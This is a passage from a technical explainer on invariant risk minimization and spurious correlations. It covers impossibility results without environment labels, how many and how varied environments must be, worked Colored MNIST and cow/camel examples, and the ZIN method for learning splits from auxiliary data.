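In words, for every causal explanation of the pool there is another that fits it equally well, and in which at least one of the spurious features is a direct cause of the label. (Lin and colleagues do not explain the condition P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. Presumably it ensures that the conditional probabilities in the proof exist.)

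The proof swaps the roles of the features. By the ordinary rules of probability, we can always write

P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s)

Read from left to right, this describes how to generate the data in a different order. The spurious features come first, then a label that depends on them, and then the features that used to be invariant. The causal model also requires each step to be a function of its causes and some independent noise. The proof does this in a standard way, by drawing a random number η between 0 and 1 and picking the value at which the cumulative probability reaches η. In the example, if the colour is 1, the label is 0 when η is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise, so the label matches the colour 85% of the time. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps just one of them.

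This argument reproduces only the pooled distribution, while the counterexample constructs separate environments in which the demoted feature behaves differently. This difference doesn't matter under the causal definition, which counts a feature that is not a direct cause as spurious even if its relation to the label never changed in training. But if the question is whether the relation changed between training environments, the counterexample is the stronger evidence, because its two processes differ on that point. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a similar counterexample for graphs.

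### Similar limits in other fields

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem with older results about what cannot be identified from data alone, including one from causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables cause which. If two variables are correlated, a model in which A causes B and one in which B causes A can often produce the same joint distribution. The counterexample depends on this ambiguity, since shape causes the label in one process and the label causes shape in the other. Even for MNIST, people disagree about the direction. Arjovsky and colleagues mention Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels, and the opposing view that the pixels cause the label, because an annotator looks at them before choosing it.

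A similar problem also arises in independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. There is essentially one solution if the mixing is linear and the signals are not Gaussian, but many different sets of signals fit the same recordings if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

The closest parallel is probably with unsupervised disentanglement, which tries to learn a representation whose separate coordinates correspond to separate factors in the data, such as the position and colour of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. If two independent factors each have a standard Gaussian distribution, rotating them by 45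 degrees gives new coordinates that are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes both original factors. A model that builds images from the original factors and one that builds the same images from the rotated ones produce the same distribution of images. A representation that separates the factors of one model therefore mixes those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the impossibility holds even with infinite data.

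Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without access to the true factors. They left open the possibility that the task can be solved in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit. In linear independent component analysis, for example, restricting the mixing to linear functions makes the problem solvable.

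### Colored MNIST with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues tested their counterexample on images. The stable-shape process describes Colored MNIST, so they built a second dataset, MCOLOR, from the stable-colour process. In MCOLOR, colour is the invariant feature, and the digit's shape matches the label only 10% of the time at test. Someone sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones would want a model to ignore shape and trust colour. Doing the same with digits may seem odd, but only because we know what digits are for.

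They compared ordinary ERM, IRM with the true environment labels, and two methods that work without environment labels. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers a partition from the errors of a reference model. LfF (learning from failure) gives extra weight to examples that a first, biased model gets wrong. They also trained ERM on the invariant feature alone, to show what a model could achieve if somebody told it which feature to use. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

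| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| IRM with environment labels | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| LfF | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |

Each of the three methods without environment labels does far worse than guessing on one of the datasets. ERM relies on colour both times because colour is the better predictor in both pools, which is wrong for Colored MNIST but happens to be right for MCOLOR. EIIL relies on shape both times, so it succeeds on Colored MNIST and fails on MCOLOR. A reader who saw only the Colored MNIST results, where EIIL looks as good as IRM, might conclude that environment labels are unnecessary.

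The training accuracies show why this happens. They are almost the same on the two datasets for ERM and LfF, and within two points for EIIL. This is expected, because the two pools have the same distribution of shape, colour and label, so a method that uses only the pool has no information to distinguish them. IRM's training accuracy is 71.4% on one dataset and 84.9% on the other, because it uses the environment labels and learns a different feature each time. If we did not know which dataset we had and averaged the two test accuracies, ERM would score about 47%, LfF 48% and EIIL 43%, all below guessing, while IRM would score about 76%.

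The experiment uses two artificial datasets chosen to be indistinguishable, so it doesn't show how often real datasets resemble MCOLOR. If spurious features are usually easier to learn than invariant ones, as they are in Colored MNIST, EIIL might work well on most problems people care about.

### Methods that rely on an assumption

The theorem shows that no method works for every data-generating process, but a method may still work for every process that satisfies a stated assumption. For example, suppose the spurious feature is always the better predictor in the pooled data. In the counterexample, colour matches the label more often than shape does, so colour must be spurious, and the stable-shape process must be the true one.

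Lin and colleagues think that assumptions of this kind explain earlier methods' good results without environment labels. EIIL and LfF need a first model that relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature. Another family of methods, heterogeneous risk minimization, clusters the examples and relies on spurious features differing more between clusters than invariant ones do. Lin and colleagues ask for such built-in assumptions, called inductive biases in machine learning, to be stated more openly.

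Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the pooled data can't confirm it. Colored MNIST satisfies the assumption that the spurious feature predicts better, and MCOLOR violates it, although their pooled data have the same distribution. Evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how people collected the data or a few examples gathered under new conditions. The ZIN method instead uses recorded facts about each example, such as its time or location.

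Other assumptions are about causal structure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* that a method called TIVA can find the invariant features from inputs and labels alone, provided that the input also contains a third kind of feature. These features must be independent of the label, but the relation between the spurious features and the label must vary with them. Suppose that the pictures from one environment were brighter than those from the other, and that brightness was independent of the label. Splitting the pool by brightness would then roughly restore the two environments.

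Tan and colleagues say that this does not contradict Theorem 1, and their assumptions explain why. The pooled brighter and darker pictures could still come from a process in which brightness directly causes the label but its effects cancel out exactly, so that the two look independent. TIVA rules this out by assuming faithfulness, a standard condition in causal discovery under which variables that are independent in the data have no such hidden causal connection. Whether brightness is independent of the label can be checked in the data, but faithfulness is a claim about the process that produced the data, so one has to accept it on other grounds. TIVA also cannot work if the input has no feature of the third kind, as in the original counterexample, which has only shape and colour.

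### When ordinary training is enough

The counterexample relies on label noise. Colour is the better predictor in Colored MNIST only because Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, and many real classification tasks have much less noise.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this point in an imaginary conversation between two students at the end of their paper. People label many benchmark datasets by looking at the input, and dataset makers often ask several annotators to agree, so the label is almost a deterministic function of the picture. If annotators in every environment work the same way, the relation between the whole picture and its label is stable, and ERM has a good chance of learning it. The students make a stronger claim about the realizable case, in which some model in the class under consideration makes no errors. The best invariant predictor then has zero error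 in every environment, so minimizing training error is a sensible way to look for it, though they add that this would take data from many environments.

If we remove the noise from the stable-shape process, Y always equals X₁. Shape then matches the label in every pooled example, while colour matches in only 85%. With enough data, ERM therefore learns to predict from shape without any environment labels, and its predictions stay correct when the colours reverse at test.

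The rival explanation is also weaker here. The stable-colour process could produce this pool only if shape matched the label 100% of the time on average across the two environments, and therefore in each. The correlation between shape and label would then not have varied in training. It might still fail in a new environment, but environment labels would not have helped predict that either.

With a little noise, the pooled data are ambiguous again, but less so. If shape matches the label in 99% of the pooled examples, the match rate could be 99% in each of two equally large environments, or as far apart as 100% and 98%. ERM still selects shape over colour, and shape predicts the label with at least 98% accuracy in both training environments.

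*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) supports this with a theoretical result for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the relation between the label and the whole input does not. Given enough samples and the paper's other assumptions, every ERM or IRM solution has, with high probability, an error close to the lowest possible. The guarantee requires no more samples for ERM than for IRM.

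These arguments depend on having enough examples that break the spurious correlation. In the noise-free version of the counterexample, the 15% of pictures with the "wrong" colour are the only evidence against colour. If the training data had no such pictures, both features would predict perfectly and ERM could choose either. With only a few, a large network may learn colour and memorize the exceptions. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird in each picture determines the label almost without noise, but few training images break the link between bird and background, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was far below its average.

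Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a regression problem in which the label is an exact function of its cause, but the input has twice as many dimensions as there are training examples. Many rules then fit the training data perfectly, and common training procedures favour the simplest. Here, predicting from the cause takes very large weights and predicting from an effect takes very small ones, so training tends to produce a rule that predicts from the effect.

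Noise-free labels also cause problems for invariant methods. Lin and colleagues point out that if the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly, a model that uses it together with a spurious feature has zero error in every environment. Its invariance penalty is therefore zero, and the method can't identify the second feature as spurious. They expect this to be rare because most labels have some noise.

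The amount of noise depends largely on where the labels come from. An annotator who names the animal in a photograph uses only the photograph. But in an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, so the label comes from the tissue rather than the image. The X-ray may leave the diagnosis uncertain no matter how good the model is, and its relation to the biopsy result can change from one hospital to another. The students expect a search for invariance to be most useful for this kind of problem, and the counterexample applies here if the hospitals' scans are pooled.

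## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

An invariant method with complete environment labels can still fail if the environments are too few or too alike. In the counterexample with shape and colour, two labelled environments are enough because there is only one spurious feature and its match rate differs by ten percentage points between them. Real images have many features that might be spurious, and the environments must vary in ways that expose all of them. Several theorems give the number of environments needed.

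### The count in the original theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues proved their result for linear models. Let d be the number of input dimensions and r the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose a representation satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment. It then also satisfies the constraint in all other environments, provided that the training environments are in "linear general position" and number more than

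d − r + d/r

General position means that the environments do not line up in a way that makes one redundant. The count comes from what is needed to rule out an incorrect linear rule. In each environment, the rule's error rises fastest when the rule is changed in a particular direction. The rule satisfies IRM's constraint only if the representation discards all of these directions, and a representation of rank r discards only d − r independent directions. IRM therefore rejects the rule if the environments supply more than d − r independent directions. The extra d/r environments ensure that this happens for every incorrect rule at once.

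With ten input dimensions, a representation that keeps one feature needs more than 10 − 1 + 10 = 19 environments, so at least 20, while one that keeps five features needs at least 8. Arjovsky and colleagues find this trend encouraging because keeping more features discards less information about the problem.

The required number of environments grows with the size of the input, so it is large for images. The Colored MNIST network received 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels, or 392 numbers. A linear representation that kept one feature of such an input would need 784 environments, but the experiment had two. Arjovsky and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data with 20 input dimensions, ten for causes of the label and ten for effects. The formula gives 13 environments even for a representation that keeps all ten causes. With only three, IRM still estimated the weights more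 accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem's count of required environments pessimistic and remark that two are often enough. They believe this happens when only the causal features give the same expected label in two different environments. They could not prove a similar count for nonlinear representations.

There is a proof that almost all sets of environments are in general position, provided there are enough of them. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the environments' statistics are drawn from a continuous distribution. Datasets do not arise that way, and some divisions, such as a random split of a pool, are exceptions by construction.

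### A mixture of spurious features that looks invariant

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) measures difficulty by the number of spurious dimensions. The number of pixels would be a poor measure, since a large image may vary in only a few relevant ways. In the paper's model, the label is 1 or −1, and each feature is Gaussian with a mean that depends on the label. The means and variances of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features change. The learner's input is a one-to-one function of all these features, such as an image.

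Suppose that this function is linear, that there are E training environments and d_e spurious dimensions, and that data are unlimited. Their theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has any predictive value uses only invariant features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

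In the second case, IRM learns the wrong representation even if training works perfectly, because its objective is to minimize error within the constraint.

A small example shows how a spurious representation can satisfy the constraint. A classifier has to distinguish equal numbers of cows and camels using three scores, for the animal's shape, the background and the lighting. For a given animal, the scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The table gives the average scores for cows, and the averages for camels are the negatives of these.

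| Average score for cows | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lighting | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Background and lighting are both spurious, and IRM would reject either one alone. The best classifier weights a score by twice its mean divided by its variance, so the weight on background is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. But the differences between the environments cancel out when the two scores are added. The sum has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 2 in both, and it looks invariant.

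The next table gives each rule's accuracy in per cent. In the test environment, background and lighting have means of −1.5 and −0.5 for cows, so both correlations reverse.

| Rule based on | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Background | 69.1 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| Lighting | 93.3 | 69.1 | 30.9 |
| Background + lighting | 92.1 | 92.1 | 7.9 |
| Shape + background + lighting | 95.8 | 95.8 | 28.2 |

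IRM would choose the last rule, because it is the most accurate in training of the rules whose weights stay the same. Even the sum of background and lighting, which ignores the animal, is more accurate in training than shape. Some variants of IRM also require equal error in all environments, but this would not help here, because the sum has the same distribution for each animal in both environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several such variants.

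Suppose a third environment has means of 1.5 for both background and lighting. The sum then has a mean of 3 and a best weight of 3, so IRM rejects it, and no other mixture of the two scores passes in all three environments. This agrees with the theorem, since there are more environments than spurious dimensions. If the third environment instead has means of 1 and 1, the sum still has a mean of 2 and IRM still accepts it. An additional environment therefore helps only if the sum has a different mean there than in the earlier ones.

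### When two environments are enough

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that, under certain assumptions, almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM constraint when both distributions are known exactly. They assume that the input has finitely many possible values and that each environment corresponds to a parameter θ, such as the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. They also assume that the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, which means that a power series describes them near every point.

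The reason is that an analytic function of one parameter is either zero everywhere or zero only at isolated points. A representation of finitely many inputs can only merge some of them, so there are finitely many representations to check. For each one, the difference in expected label between two environments is an analytic function of θ. If a representation is not invariant across the whole family, this difference will almost certainly be nonzero when the second environment is chosen at random. The cow and camel example does not satisfy these assumptions, because its scores are continuous and a representation can mix background and lighting in any proportion, including the one that balances the two environments.

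The assumption about θ is also essential. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments whose probabilities change continuously but not analytically with θ. A learner could see every environment in this family with θ between 0 and 1/4 and still accept a predictor that is not invariant for larger θ. So even infinitely many environments may not be enough if they all come from one part of the range.

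### The nonlinear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more serious failure for nonlinear representations, such as those neural networks compute. They draw a ball around the spurious features' average values in each training environment, making the balls big enough to contain nearly all the training examples. They then construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside these balls and, like ERM, uses all the features outside them.

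This predictor almost matches the ideal one on the training data. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of radius, the two differ on at most about four training examples in a million, so IRM's penalty is tiny. If a new environment's averages are far from the old ones, hardly any of its examples fall inside the balls, and the predictor acts like ERM. If the new environment also reverses the spurious correlations strongly enough, the predictor's error rate is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

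This theorem shows that a bad predictor with almost no penalty exists, but not that a network would learn it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, so a representation can in effect memorize where each one is. They cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can improve on ERM only if the environments overlap considerably. The environments must therefore differ enough to expose spurious features but still share many inputs, so that they can be compared.

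### What the practical penalty misses

The theorems so far concern IRM's full constraint. IRMv1, the version people train in practice, checks only whether rescaling all predictions would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues found that this weaker test can accept a spurious predictor that the full constraint would reject.

Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The label, the shape and the colour are each 1 or −1, and a predictor outputs a number, with larger values meaning more confidence in 1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with it at a rate β, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. Let u be the prediction when shape and colour are both 1, and v the prediction when shape is 1 and colour is −1. In the two opposite cases the predictions are −u and −v. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

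u²(0.9 − 0.8β) + v²(0.1 + 0.8β) = u(0.9 − β) + v(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so a predictor that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at every value. There are four such predictors. One has u = v = 0 and predicts nothing, and another has u = v = 0.8 and uses only shape. The other two use colour as well, and their u and v are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order.

These last two pass because their mistakes cancel. With u = 0.956 and v = 0.294, the predictor is slightly too confident in the first training environment when shape and colour agree, where the correct average is 0.946, and not confident enough when they disagree, where the correct average is 0.385. Scaling the predictions up would worsen the first mistake and scaling them down would worsen the second, so the penalty does not pick up either one.

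The table shows the average loss, which is half the squared error. The test environment has β = 90%, and "scalar IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as its penalty weight grows.

| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, β = 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, β = 90% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the predictor they list gives 0.30. The order of the methods is the same either way.)

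Scalar IRM depends on colour even more than ERM does. In this example, that harms only its confidence, because all three predictors choose the label that shape indicates and are right 90% of the time at test. Adding environments does not correct the problem by itself, because scalar IRM chooses the shape-only predictor only if the average β across the training environments is between about 29% and 71%, so colour must be a fairly weak clue on average.

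IRMv1 succeeded on the original Colored MNIST, which has enough label noise to avoid this failure. Shape disagrees with the label there in 25% of cases, and the same algebra shows that the two extra solutions disappear once the disagreement exceeds about 15%.

Kamath and colleagues also show that the exact constraint is sensitive to small errors. They start with three environments in which scalar IRM finds an invariant predictor, then alter the rates by up to half a percentage point to imitate the sampling error typical of an environment with about 7,500 examples. No useful predictor then satisfies the constraint exactly, and scalar IRM predicts zero for every input. IRMv1 tolerates small discrepancies when its penalty weight is moderate. The weight must be large enough to discourage spurious features but small enough that noise doesn't lead the method to reject invariant ones.

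### Measuring how different the environments are

The number of environments doesn't measure how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a separation parameter γ. For each spurious feature, they calculate its average value given the invariant features in each environment, then subtract the lowest average from the highest. They then take the feature with the largest squared gap, average that squared gap over the values of the invariant features, and take the square root. If γ is zero in their linear model, no amount of data can identify the invariant features.

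With d dimensions in total, of which k are invariant, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

Here |E| is the number of environments. With fewer than half this number of examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method's error shrinks steadily as data accumulate. The formula omits a constant that depends on factors such as noise, so it is useful for comparisons rather than absolute numbers. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed from each environment, whereas doubling the number of environments only halves it, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

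The formula assumes that the environments vary in every spurious direction, which γ alone does not guarantee. In the cow and camel example, the averages for background and lighting each differ by 1 between the two environments, but their sum does not differ at all. Zhou and colleagues check for this with a matrix built from the differences between environments:

F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments

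The vector μₑ describes how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in environment e. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures the variation in the direction with the least variation. In the example, it is 0 with the two original environments and stays 0 after adding a third with means of 1 and 1. It rises to 1 if the third environment instead has means of 1.5 and 1.5.

For F to cover all d − k spurious directions, there must be at least d − k + 1 environments. This matches the count in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, although the two papers use different models. The condition is sufficient, but fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. Most of Zhou and colleagues' simulations have 20 dimensions, four of them invariant, and use four environments, although the condition requires 17. The task there is to select individual features rather than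 arbitrary mixtures. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features selected correctly from 20% to 100%. In another test, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%.

### When the search itself is too hard

Even with enough varied environments and data, finding the invariant features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single invariant direction, a combination of a few variables hidden among many. An exhaustive search over candidate directions finds it with a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 variables from 100. Under a certain assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) can solve all these problems with the same moderate number of examples.

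The assumption is that a particular kind of sparse prediction problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that its hardness implies their assumption. The difficulty comes from finding the predictive variables, not from comparing environments. Their construction needs only two environments and one additional spurious variable.

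The result therefore gives little evidence about how often real datasets are this hard. In simulations designed to contain many nearly invariant features, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but this too reflects how the simulations were built. The theorem does show that an invariant method's failure doesn't prove it lacked data or diversity.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

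Searching for the most varied environments makes it harder to be sure that any relation is invariant, because each new environment might change how the label depends on its causes. If that happens, the relation that the method is looking for no longer exists. For instance, if one country's annotators count water buffalo as cows, IRM has to reject animal shape, just as it rejects grass, because its relation to the label changes between environments.

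Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, show that prediction is sometimes still possible. They write the probability of label y, given selected features with value x in environment e, as

P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in all environments. The function ψᵉ may change, but it must not depend on the label, so unlabelled examples from the new environment are enough to estimate it.

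The earlier example of exposure, illness and fever can show how this works. Suppose that among people with a certain exposure to a virus, the ill have an average temperature of 39°C and the healthy 37°C at every hospital. At the old hospitals, 60% of people with this exposure were ill. A new hospital faces a different strain, so the old rate no longer applies, and nobody has diagnosed its patients yet. Their temperatures average 37.5°C. If p is the share who are ill, then

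39p + 37(1 − p) = 37.5

and p is 0.25. A classifier based on exposure should therefore predict "healthy" for these patients, although the data from the old hospitals would suggest "ill". The temperatures for ill and healthy people come from the labelled training data, and the average of 37.5°C comes from the new hospital's unlabelled records.

Here the useful clue is an effect of the label, which reverses the usual roles. IRM would normally discard fever, since its relation to illness changes when the rate of illness changes. Goddard and Xiang rely on a different relation, the average temperature given illness and exposure, which has to be stable. Their method would fail if the new hospital gave all its patients a drug against fever. With L classes, the method generally needs L − 1 such stable effects or an additional assumption about the form of the probabilities.

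In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, the method averaged about 95% accuracy in the new environment, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. But the simulations were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, and unlike the ordinary network, the method adapted using unlabelled test data. Goddard and Xiang also tested it on a light tunnel, a tabletop optical device with a known causal structure. The task was to infer whether a lamp's green component was set to a low, medium or high level, and each environment favoured a different range. The neural version of the method was more accurate than all the alternatives, whichever environment they held out. This test used three deliberately created environments and a small number of measured variables. Applying the method to photographs would first require finding features that the label affects in a stable way.

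### Explaining the weak results with natural environments

Invariant methods have a mixed record on environments that nobody designed to expose a shortcut. The best-known evidence is DomainBed, a comparison of methods by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary, ERM matched the best available results on new environments when combined with up-to-date networks and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). More than five years later, in 2026, Zhou and colleagues still write that invariant methods sometimes help and sometimes do not.

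A shortage of environments is a plausible reason. The WILDS tissue images come from only five hospitals. Even training on all four hospitals not used for testing would cover only three spurious dimensions by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, and patients, stains and scanners can each affect an image in several ways. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shifts in benchmarks like DomainBed may also be too subtle and involve too many dimensions for efficient methods to exploit.

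Poor optimization probably contributes, since IRMv1's objective has many local solutions, but it cannot fully explain the failure. In the two-bit example, Kamath and colleagues compared all the relevant solutions directly instead of using gradient descent, and the best one still used colour. When they trained neural networks on an image version of the same problem, IRMv1's test loss was about the same as ERM's, although in theory it should have been higher. Imperfect training may therefore have hidden part of the failure.

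There is stronger evidence that model selection matters. Every invariant method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight, and there is no established way to choose them without data from the test environment. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the model with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. Kamath and colleagues repeated the task 100 times with random settings and a squared-error loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM. But if they had selected the IRMv1 model using only the training environments, which are all a practitioner facing an unknown environment has, its test loss would have been clearly higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

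The choice of benchmark can also hide the benefit of invariance. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour beats a perfect shape classifier in any test environment where colour matches the label in more than 75% of cases. If natural shifts weaken spurious correlations without reversing them, ERM can outperform even a method that has found exactly the right features. This is consistent with the text experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, in which IRM beat ERM only on the data with reversed shortcuts.

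One way to test whether diversity is the main problem is to vary it and see whether IRM's lead over ERM grows. Zhou and colleagues report worst-group accuracy at two levels of diversity on Waterbirds, on a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise than the original, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is spurious:

| Dataset | Diversity | ERM | IRM | IRM's lead in points |
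|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST variant | low | 54% | 61% | 7 |
| Colored MNIST variant | high | 76% | 84% | 8 |
| CelebA | low | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| CelebA | high | 89% | 90% | 1 |
| Waterbirds | low | 68% | 74% | 6 |
| Waterbirds | high | 84% | 86% | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues interpret the higher scores as support for the role of diversity, but ERM also improves, and it improves more than IRM on the two photographic datasets. "High diversity" for those datasets meant removing a bias that the environments shared, which makes the task easier for any method. On the Colored MNIST variant, they varied the difference between the training environments directly. IRM led ERM by seven points even when the environments were identical and so contained no information about which feature is invariant. Most of IRM's lead on this dataset must therefore have come from something other than comparing environments,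 perhaps the penalty's effect on how the network trains.

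## Splitting a dataset by time, place and other recorded information

Many datasets without environment labels still record a date, a location or some other fact about each example. Researchers can use this information to divide the data, for instance into photographs from before and after a certain year. But dividing by an unsuitable variable can make a stable relation look unstable.

### A rule for choosing the variable

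Peters and colleagues considered how to split data that all come from one experimental setting. Their rule is to split only on a variable U that is known not to be an effect of the label, whether direct or indirect. Timing can settle this, since nothing that happened before the label was determined can be its effect. If U meets the requirement, and no hidden variable influences the label, then

Y given X_S\* has the same distribution as Y given X_S\* and h(U) = z

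Here X_S\* is the set of all direct causes of the label, and h is any function of U, such as one that rounds a date to the year. The relation between the label and its direct causes is therefore the same in every part of the data, and invariant causal prediction's guarantee against reporting false causes still holds. Peters and colleagues left open how many of the true causes such a split can reveal, and a random split satisfies their rule but reveals none.

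Colored MNIST shows what happens when someone breaks the rule. Colour is an effect of the label there. Suppose we pool the two training environments and then split the pictures into red and green. In the whole pool, 75% of the pictures of digits 5 to 9 have the label 1. A red picture of one of these digits has the label 1 if both features match the label and 0 if neither does. We know how common each case is in the pool, so the share with label 1 is

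0.6375 / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.944

For green pictures of the same digits, the label is 1 if only the shape matches and 0 if only the colour does, which gives

0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.2125) = 0.346

| Share of pictures with label 1 | Whole pool | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 5 to 9 | 75% | 94.4% | 34.6% |
| Digits 0 to 4 | 25% | 65.4% | 5.6% |

Shape, the feature we want to keep, now fails the invariance condition badly. Colour passes because the condition compares the same feature value in two environments, and no colour occurs in both. A classifier that uses shape and colour together passes for the same reason, so IRM would accept the ordinary ERM solution. Shape's failure is easy to overlook because shape still matches the label in 75% of the pictures of each colour, and the failure appears only when we look at each class of digit separately.

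### How ZIN learns a split

Peters and colleagues leave the function h to the researcher. Lin and colleagues, having proved that inputs and labels alone are not enough, proposed to learn it from auxiliary information, which they call Z. Their method, ZIN, has four parts:

1. A small network ρ reads only Z and divides each example among K environments. For a photograph taken in June it might output 0.9 for environment 1 and 0.1 for environment 2. The researcher chooses K in advance.
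2. A representation Φ and a shared classifier ω predict the label from the input, as in IRM.
3. For each environment k, a separate classifier ω_k uses the same features but trains only on that environment, with each example weighted by its share.
4. The penalty is the amount by which the separate classifiers reduce the loss. If they cannot reduce it at all, the shared classifier is already optimal in every environment, as IRM requires.

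The full objective is

min over ω and Φ, max over ρ and ω₁, …, ω_K, of R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σₖ [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)]

where R is the average loss on the pool and R_k is the weighted loss in environment k:

R_k(ω, Φ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ρ_k(zᵢ) · ℓ(f_ω(Φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The maximization over ρ finds the split on which the current features look least stable. The minimization then finds features that predict well and stay stable even on that split.

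We can calculate these quantities for Colored MNIST. The table uses cross-entropy in bits, assumes unlimited data, and compares a Z that records the true environment with one that records the colour.

| Features used | Loss of the shared classifier | Penalty if Z is the environment | Penalty if Z is the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Shape and colour | 0.511 | 0.012 | 0 |

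If Z is the environment, shape has the lowest total once λ exceeds about 24. λ has to be this large because the two environments differ only slightly, so the penalty on colour is small. If Z is the colour, shape does not have the lowest total at any λ, and ZIN returns the ERM solution.

The objective is hard to optimize directly, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. They replace the penalty with the squared gradient from IRMv1 and train in two stages. In the first, they train the model by ERM while optimizing ρ to find the split with the largest penalty. They then freeze ρ and train the invariant model. They criticise EIIL, which infers a partition from a reference model's errors, because its two stages cannot be optimized jointly, but in practice ZIN has the same weakness. ZIN still differs from EIIL in that ρ takes only Z as input.

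### Two conditions on the auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the right features if Z satisfies two conditions. They state the conditions in terms of conditional entropy, H(Y | A), which measures the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once A is known. Under cross-entropy loss, H(Y | A) equals the loss of the best possible classifier based on A.

- Invariance preserving: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ
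- Non-invariance distinguishing: for every spurious feature X_sᵏ, some ρ gives H(Y | X_sᵏ) − H(Y | X_sᵏ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C > 0

Once we know the invariant features, no split based on Z may give us more information about the label. But for each spurious feature, there must be some split that adds information about the label beyond what that feature provides.

Both conditions are also necessary. If a split makes the invariant features look unstable, the method penalizes them, and with a large λ it discards some of them. If a spurious feature looks stable in every split, the method does not penalize it and keeps it because it improves the predictions.

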